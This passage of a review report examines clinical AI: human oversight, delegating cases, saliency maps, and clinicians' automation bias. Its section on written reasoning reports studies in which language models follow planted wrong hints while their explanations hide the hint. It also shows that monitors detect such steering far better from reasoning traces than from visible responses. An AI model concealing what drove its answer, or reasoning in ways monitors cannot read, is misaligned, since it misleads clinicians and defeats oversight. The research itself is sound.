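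Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt that hospitals can rely on clinicians to meet such conditions. They note that US and European authorities and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, which assumes that people already working at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably catch the errors of complex software. They call this assumption "fragile". Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, go further and call human review more "symbolic reassurance" than protection, partly because a single reviewer may not detect harms to particular groups of patients. A doctor who sees one wrongly reassuring result can't tell that the software makes the same mistake with most similar patients.

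These are good reasons not to assume that $c$ is high, but they don't show that it is below the break-even point, which depends on the task. A hospital could estimate $c$ by giving reviewers some cases with known errors.

### The case for keeping the reviewer

A reviewer helps most when the AI fails unexpectedly. Suppose a system normally errs on 1% of cases, but on 20% after an unreported change of scanner. With $c$ at 60% and $o$ at 2%, review adds about 14 errors per 1,000 cases in normal times and prevents 104 after the change. Review would reduce errors overall if more than about 12% of cases fell in periods like the one after the change. This estimate is optimistic because a clinician who has watched the AI succeed for months may no longer catch 60% of its errors.

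Clinicians can also use information the software lacks, such as findings from examining the patient or answers to further questions. People and software often make different mistakes, so a clinician may recognise an image artefact that misled the AI, even if she is less accurate overall.

The evidence for removing clinicians comes largely from tests that leave out much of their work. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that AI alone can outperform people who use the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, but adds that these tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI. Replying to the *JAMA* essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says AI may do a task better without improving patients' health. He notes that the software in the Kenyan trial improved the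 documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, gives a different reason in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He says physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. That is a reason for a patient with chest pain to see a doctor, but it doesn't follow that the doctor should check every output of every tool.

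### Controls for a system that acts alone

Without a reviewer, $c$ is zero and every error takes effect unless another control prevents it. Limiting the intended use to patients and settings for which the system has been tested can lower $e$. The system should also reject unsuitable inputs, such as a blurred photograph, although someone else then has to provide the diagnosis.

Escalation deals with cases the system can process but might get wrong. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system for prostate scans that rules out some cases and sends uncertain ones for manual review. Users can also send a case to a radiologist if the output seems inconsistent with the scan, so they can catch errors the software doesn't detect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that a safe handover requires the person taking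 over to understand the situation. A radiologist who receives a scan can start from the beginning, but a doctor who takes over a sedation pump during an operation has to learn quickly which drugs the patient has already received.

Limiting what software can do reduces the harm an error can cause. A developer might let the software order a repeat blood test but not start a drug, or might set a maximum dose. These limits matter most for agents, which can take several steps before anyone checks them. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that people overseeing an agent may need to see what it has done, what it will do next and when it will stop or request help.

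The remaining control is later review. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers or hospitals look for problems across many cases and change the system or the way people use it. Systemic oversight can reveal patterns that a single reviewer misses. It is a reasonable substitute for real-time oversight if doctors can still reverse an error when they find it, but a poor one for errors they can't reverse, such as a fatal overdose. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, similarly argues that protection should increase with the AI's authority and the potential harm, and should take account of reversibility and urgency.

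### Delegating only some cases

Hospitals can also let AI act alone on some cases and have clinicians handle the rest, as ChestLink's users do with normal chest X-rays. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia and colleagues propose criteria for assigning each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician who sees the AI's prediction. Earlier schemes relied mainly on the AI's prediction and confidence, but these criteria also include the patient's history, the consequences of a mistake, and the known weaknesses of both the software and clinicians. Jia and colleagues think this approach suits image analysis and laboratory work better than intensive care, where patients vary widely and treatment needs constant adjustment.

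One example is COBIx, a tool that classifies biopsies from the large bowel, of which 30% to 40% are normal. Some slides go straight to a pathologist because their quality is poor, or because the patient has had a transplant and may have a complication that COBIx can't recognise. Pathologists also review every slide that COBIx classifies as abnormal or isn't confident about. COBIx would report a case alone only if it was confident that the biopsy was normal and the endoscopist, who looked inside the bowel while taking the sample, had also seen nothing abnormal. The endoscopist's findings are a valuable check because they don't come from COBIx.

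How well delegation works depends on how well the system identifies easy cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 50 AI errors, the system might decide 800 itself and hand over 200, of which clinicians get 10%, or 20, wrong. If only 10 of the AI's errors are among the 800, the total is 30, compared with 39 when the good reviewer checked every case, and clinicians see only a fifth as many cases. But if the system identifies easy cases poorly and 35 of its errors are among the 800, the total is 55, which is worse than the AI alone.

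Staff might not notice whether the system was sorting cases well or badly, since it would issue 800 reports and hand over 200 cases either way. If a pathologist rechecked 40 of the 800 reports at random, the chance of finding no errors would be about 60% with good sorting and still 16% with bad sorting.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so misjudgement is a real danger. Jia and colleagues therefore want developers to calibrate COBIx's confidence scores, so that it is correct on 90% of the slides it scores at 0.9. But calibration describes an average, so COBIx could be well calibrated and still miss every case of a rare disease. The endoscopist may miss the disease too. Spirochetosis, a bacterial infection of the bowel, changes the tissue very little, so Jia and colleagues suggest that doctors who suspect it should send the biopsy to a pathologist, which works only if someone suspects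 the infection.

Delegation may also save less work than it appears to, since the AI takes the quickest cases. Suppose it reports 300 of 1,000 biopsies, which would each have taken a pathologist two minutes, and leaves 700 that take six minutes each. The pathologists have 30% fewer cases but only 12.5% less work. Jia and colleagues also worry about training, because clinicians traditionally learn on simple cases. Pathologists who rarely see healthy tissue may forget how common it is and start to diagnose disease where there is none.

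## Tests of what explanations reveal about clinical models

A clinician with no independent evidence about a case may have only the AI's explanation to judge its output by. Researchers can test, without involving clinicians, how much such explanations reveal. They change a model or its input in a known way and see whether the explanation changes too, or they compare the explanations of right outputs with those of wrong ones. Most of these tests concern heat maps on medical images and the written reasoning of language models.

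### From gradients to a heat map

A saliency map is a heat map meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. The simplest version, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it, is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values and $S$ is the model's score for a diagnosis. Each entry in the map is the rate at which the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, its derivative is 0.2, and the software colours it more strongly than a pixel with a derivative of 0.001. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the pixels.

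A gradient map measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the input, which isn't quite the same as what produced the score. For the linear model $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input, so every patient would get the same map.

Grad-CAM, a common choice for medical images, starts from a later stage of the network. A convolutional network slides thousands of small pattern detectors over an image. Its last layers produce one coarse grid per detector, called a channel, which records where that detector's pattern appears. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

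1. Calculate the gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to every cell of every channel.
2. Average the gradients within each channel $k$ to get a single weight, $\alpha_k$.
3. Multiply each channel's grid $A_k$ by its weight and add the grids together.
4. Set negative cells to zero and stretch the result to the size of the image.

For the cell at position $(u, v)$, this gives

$$L(u,v) = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\right)$$

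With two channels weighted 2 and −1, a cell with activations of 3 and 1 scores 5 and appears hot. A cell with activations of 1 and 4 scores −2 and stays blank. Real networks have many more channels, but their grids are still coarse. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a network with 1,024 channels on a 10 × 10 grid. Their X-rays were 320 pixels wide, so each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels, too coarse to outline a small nodule.

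### Early tests of saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map that explains a model should change if the model loses what it learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps each time. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps barely changed for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, or for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model.

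A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, so they could only memorise their training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had mattered. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

The reply *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend on the images. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The original failures may therefore be weaker evidence against the method than they seemed. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong part of a lung.

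Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' markings of ten common findings. Every method did worse than the radiologists at locating the findings, according to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It was also less accurate when the model was less confident, which is when a doctor would most want help.

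### Saliency maps at a new hospital

A model can use the right part of the lung and still give the wrong diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues therefore tested whether heat maps help to identify wrong outputs. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on X-rays from one US hospital. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

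On the 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had also located, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The corresponding figure for the radiologists was 88.8%.

To measure whether a map was plausible, the researchers calculated

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

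If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heat, $E$ is 1.5. For the convolutional network, the median $E$ was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and incorrect positive findings. At the training hospital, $E$ distinguished correct from incorrect positives no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold, had an AUROC of 0.65.

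In Hanoi, $E$ helped identify errors, but confidence helped more. Of the network's positive findings, 56.6% were wrong. Keeping the more confident half cut that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps cut it only to 50.3%. Combining the two didn't help. At the training hospital, maps concentrated on the chest had gone with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they went with fewer, so an error detector tuned at the training hospital did worse in Hanoi when it included the maps.

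Chapagai and colleagues explain why wrong outputs have plausible maps. A confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a true positive. In their convolutional network, the map's values (before negative ones are removed) add up to the diagnosis score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows how the evidence is spread over the image, but it isn't an independent check on the score.

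In one of the worst failures, the convolutional network detected only 0.8% of patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the training hospital. It still ranked patients well, but the old threshold was wrong for the new hospital. A doctor who sees heat maps only beside positive findings would have had no map for the patients the network missed, whereas testing the network on local patients with known diagnoses would reveal the problem.

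Other studies report better maps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the hottest point matched the radiologists' markings in 91% of 912 images. Lung tumours on CT may be easier to locate than the mixture of findings on a chest X-ray. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians saw at least partial agreement with the expected abnormality in 95 of 100 heat maps, but all 100 came from images the model had classified correctly. Without maps from misclassified images for comparison, nobody can tell whether an implausible map is a warning sign. The study by Chapagai and colleagues is also limited, since it tested only one measure of plausibility and didn't ask radiologists to use the maps.

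### Shortcuts that ordinary accuracy tests missed

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied the kind of X-ray model that many groups built early in the pandemic. The positive images came from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a model could do well by recognising which collection an image came from. The models were almost perfect on unseen images from the same sources but did much worse on images from other hospitals.

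Explanations helped to identify the problem that the external test had revealed. Saliency maps highlighted the edges of the X-rays and the letters that technicians place on them to mark left and right. The researchers also used a generative model to turn negative images into ones that looked positive, and it altered these letters as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external tests can also miss shortcuts. For example, if two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model that recognises bedside X-rays may do well at both.

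In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict each patient's recorded race, which nobody could see in the images. On X-rays from outside hospitals, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, so the models were unlikely to be relying on one hospital's equipment. The researchers then tested other explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55, and the models still worked on heavily filtered images and on separate parts of the body.

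This shows only that information about race is available to models trained to detect disease, not that they use it. But a radiologist who can't see race in an X-ray is unlikely to notice from a heat map that a model has used it. Comparing error rates between groups of patients is a more direct check, and it works even if nobody identifies the visual cue.

### Whether written reasoning names what drove the answer

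Language models' written explanations are easier to read than heat maps but no easier to verify. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the faithfulness of the models' stated reasoning the clearest gap in clinical evaluation.

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B is wrong. If the model switches to B, they know the hint caused the switch, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If the model justifies B on medical grounds alone, its explanation is unfaithful.

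Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test on general questions in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Disclosure rates often stayed below 20%, according to *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026).

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, repeated it with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The three commercial models they tested, all from 2025, chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed wrong hints about as often as the others. It is unsurprising that models built to follow instructions would follow an explicit hint. Real records rarely contain such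 blunt hints, but they do contain earlier misdiagnoses that doctors have copied from note to note.

Linzmayer and Elhadad tested a newer commercial model, GPT-5.4, and two open models on 8,627 medical questions. They added either a fabricated clinical claim or a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct. The bare assertion misled every model more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after a fabricated claim. Assertions attributed to the patient had little effect on it, which is reassuring when the patient is wrong but would be a fault if the patient were right.

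Many language models write out long intermediate reasoning, called a trace, before the response that the user sees. In a subset of 1,153 questions, the open models' traces mentioned the misleading text in 81% to 98% of cases. The visible responses mentioned it much less often, and when it was a bare assertion, GPT-5.4's responses omitted it 87% of the time. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full trace, so a hospital using the model could read only the response.

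The difference matters for automatic monitoring. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another language model look for steered answers, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of clean ones. It caught 78% of steered answers when it read the better open model's trace, but at most 32% when it read any model's response. If 100 of 1,000 answers were steered, it would catch 78 from the traces or at most 32 from the responses, with 45 false alarms either way. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

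A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even when it doesn't mention a misleading hint, as the title of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) suggests. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning traces that never mentioned the hint, cut each off at various points, and attached the beginning to the same question without the hint. The more of a trace the model received, the more often it chose the wrong option, so the written reasoning was affecting the answer despite omitting the hint that had influenced it.

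Other tests alter the medical facts. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details such as a patient's age, or replaced "reports fever" with "does not report fever". Across 11 open models, the reasoning didn't reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. When asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, one model still discussed the acute form from the original question.

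Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers weren't necessarily wrong. A model might also take a new detail into account without mentioning it. But Xu and colleagues found that deleting or corrupting steps in the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and that the open models did about as well when they answered directly. They distinguish this "decorative" reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, because text that doesn't determine an answer may still help a reader check it. Most of their models were much smaller than current commercial ones, and for the three commercial models they had only the answers to the altered questions.

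Afolabi and colleagues got a similar result by blanking out, one at a time, the parts of the question that a model had cited. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This evidence is weaker than it seems because exam questions often include several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could reach the same answer with any one removed.

Choosing the most accurate model does not ensure that a hospital gets faithful explanations. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that each faithfulness test is tied to a particular task or shortcut, so a good result on one does not carry over to others. For example, a model whose explanations always mention when it followed a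 hint might never mention that the patient's age affected its answer.

### Looking inside medical models

Some researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its explanations. That activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. If $x$ is the original activity, $f$ the new list and $\hat{x}$ the attempt to rebuild $x$ from $f$, training typically minimises

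$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises lost information and the second penalises using many entries at once. This is meant to make each entry, or feature, represent one concept, such as fluid around the lung. *PSF-Med* (2026) applies the method to a medical model that handles both images and text. About 77 of roughly 16,000 features are active for each fragment of text.

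Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that just 10 features could preserve up to 87.8% of an imaging model's performance on later tasks. Even in the best case, some of the performance depended on information outside those 10 features. The features' names are also uncertain, because a language model proposed them. A feature labelled "pleural effusion" may respond to most effusions and also to the drainage tubes that often accompany them. A doctor who sees this feature active for a patient can't tell whether the model has detected an effusion or a tube.

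*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) studied five systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered each skin image until the system changed its prediction, and dermatologists described what was different. Some differences were in medically relevant features, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph, which shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

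These comparisons are hard to apply to a single patient. An altered image may differ from the original in several ways, and it shows one way to change the prediction, which may not involve the features that produced the original prediction. The dermatologists could identify the systems' tendencies because they saw the same kinds of change in many images.

### Finding faults during development

Developers are in a better position than doctors to use such imperfect clues. Cinà and colleagues suggest that explanations can help developers discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. A developer can look at thousands of cases, and a false lead wastes some of her time but doesn't affect a patient's treatment.

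If heat maps repeatedly highlight the letter "L" on X-rays, a developer can test whether the model relies on the letter by erasing it and rerunning the model. If the scores change, she can retrain the model on images without letters and test it at another hospital. A doctor who notices the same highlight on one patient's X-ray has reason to be suspicious, but still doesn't know whether the patient has the disease.

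## Experiments on clinicians who receive AI advice

An odd-looking heat map can protect a patient only if a doctor notices it and changes her mind. To test whether clinicians do this, researchers give them cases with known answers and vary the accompanying AI advice. Some of the advice is wrong, so the experiments also measure automation bias.

### What these experiments can measure

In the usual design, clinicians judge the same cases with and without AI, and the researchers either plant errors in the advice or choose cases on which a real system failed. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes an early example from January 2021. Twenty-two physicians diagnosed patients from 16 written descriptions, and half of the physicians also saw an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in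 eight of the 16 cases.

If researchers randomly assign which advice each clinician sees, a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the advice and not from, say, better doctors choosing to use the software. Measuring the harm done by wrong advice also requires a comparison with unaided clinicians. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted a resident's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but some residents might have made the same mistake without the AI.

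These experiments are a poor guide to how often AI would mislead clinicians in practice, where errors are rare. If an AI errs on 2% of cases, a clinician who reads 20 cases has only a one-in-three chance of seeing an error, so researchers include far more errors than clinicians would normally see. That may make participants suspicious of the AI. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites earlier research in which users' trust in automated systems dropped quickly after an error. But participants also know that no patient depends on their answers, which could make them less careful.

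The mix of patients is often unusual too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, partly to see how such a high share affects radiologists. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer.

Some experiments come closer to real work. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians reviewed the records of six simulated sepsis patients and examined a mannequin, and a researcher playing a nurse asked them what to prescribe. But the physicians saw both safe and unsafe AI recommendations within a few patients, while a doctor at work might go months without seeing an unsafe one.

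### Wrong advice on medical images

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published a much-cited experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

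| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers of all experience levels performed similarly when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experienced readers did much better than inexperienced ones when it was wrong, but even very experienced readers misread most of those mammograms. The table doesn't compare these results with unaided reading.

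Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham made that comparison in a pilot study published in July 2026, using a commercial product that made its own errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% (about ten found) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

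Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases slightly less when they had the AI. Their average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, which seems too small to explain the missed cancers. The readers may have seen some of the suspicious areas and dismissed them because the software hadn't marked them.

By contrast, readers became more accurate when the software marked something in a healthy breast. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% when they read alone. Dismissing a mark may be easier than searching for something the software missed. But automation bias may not explain the whole fall in sensitivity, because readers who simply became less willing to recall women would also miss more cancers and clear more healthy patients.

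False alarms did mislead some readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment on finding aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This supports the earlier finding that experience protects readers, although 30 readings per group are too few to show that false alarms don't affect the most experienced.

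### Language models and planted errors

The first well-known trial of a language model for diagnosis found that doctors used its advice too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

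That trial left the model's advice unaltered, whereas a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, inserted deliberate errors into some of it. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained the errors.

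Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because this is an average over all six cases, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the other three. The flawed recommendations also reduced the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

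The trial's result confirms for language models what Dratsch and colleagues found for image ratings, and it shows that wrong advice can do harm even when using it is optional. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show how much the 20 hours of training helped, only that a serious problem remained afterward. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and a model's own errors might be easier or harder to spot.

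### Combining advice with one's own judgement

Clinicians can therefore fail in two ways, by ignoring good advice and by accepting bad advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the *JAMA* essay's argument that clinicians may make a superior AI's performance worse, although many of the pooled tasks were not medical.

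Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked at how radiologists weigh AI predictions on chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both judgements came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds, and her reading and the AI's prediction each favour pneumonia by 4 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds are

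$$4 \times 4 = 16 \text{ to } 1$$

or a probability of 94%. If both are responding to the same shadow, the second adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 80%. The AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

Doctors can modify advice about treatment more easily than advice about a diagnosis, which is often a yes-or-no question. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians six difficult cases that required choosing doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand. The AI's recommendations had looked better than doctors' actual decisions across 6,928 past patients, but not in the complex cases where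 doctors most want help.

The physicians received the advice in one of three forms. The table compares how often they chose an optimal treatment with how often they would have done so by always following the AI:

| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

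Physicians who saw a single recommendation often chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same drug dose with less fluid. They did this mainly when the recommendation was poor, and more selectively than chance would suggest. Some participants said the advice made them think harder about the patient.

But the experiment also found signs of automation bias. Physicians chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. None of the three forms of advice produced significantly better decisions than no advice, although the single recommendation came close. The result is still more encouraging than those for mammograms, because it shows that doctors who receive a weak recommendation can still choose a better plan.

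### Remedies for overreliance

Less prescriptive forms of advice did not limit overreliance, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected them to, because they leave more of the reasoning to the physician. Physicians who saw several options tended to choose from them whether or not the options were good. When the AI wrongly advised against a good treatment, physicians chose that treatment in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI.

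Another proposal is to ask clinicians for their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Clinicians who answered first scored 82%, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten points and could have missed a smaller one. On final diagnoses and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

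This is weak evidence against asking clinicians for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice, because the researchers did not deliberately add errors to that advice. When the AI is usually right, showing its advice early will look beneficial, and any protection that asking first gives against bad advice will be hard to detect.

The trial also found, unexpectedly, that the AI often repeated clinicians' diagnoses when they gave it their answers first. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of these cases its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A hospital that wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore withhold the clinician's answer until the AI has finished its own analysis.

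Showing clinicians the uncertainty of AI advice has better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal with a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

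The trial tested the two cues together, so either could account for the gain. The traffic light is more promising because it can warn a doctor about a particular case, and other models may supply evidence that ChatGPT didn't. But other models may easily detect an error that researchers insert into one model's answer. If ChatGPT makes a mistake because of something common in medical texts, the other models may make it too, and the light may be green.

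The results of Agarwal and colleagues suggest another remedy, withholding the AI's output when it is uncertain. Clinicians would still see errors the AI made with high confidence, and confidence was an imperfect guide to accuracy in the chest X-ray tests by Chapagai and colleagues. A missing result could also mislead clinicians, since the mammography readers in Nottingham may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Software that withholds a result should therefore show that it hasn't assessed the case.

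### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Explanations are the remedy developers offer most often. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of them on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that 226 clinicians were assigned to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

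The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays. Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models with a deliberate bias, such as one that favoured pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Compared with the clinicians' unaided accuracy, the changes in percentage points were:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

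Biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by about two points less when heat maps were shown, a difference that could be due to chance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with heat maps in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency, but accuracy fell further without them. The heat maps failed to solve the problem, but the experiment does not show that they made it worse.

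Better explanations might have worked. In a 2024 paper in *Radiology*, Prinster and colleagues tested explanations that expert radiologists had created by hand. Their 220 participants, 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. One group saw a box around the abnormality, and the other saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis for comparison, similar to the explanations from Rudin's prototype networks.

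When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, those rates fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the AI faster whether or not it was right, which Prinster and colleagues call "simple trust".

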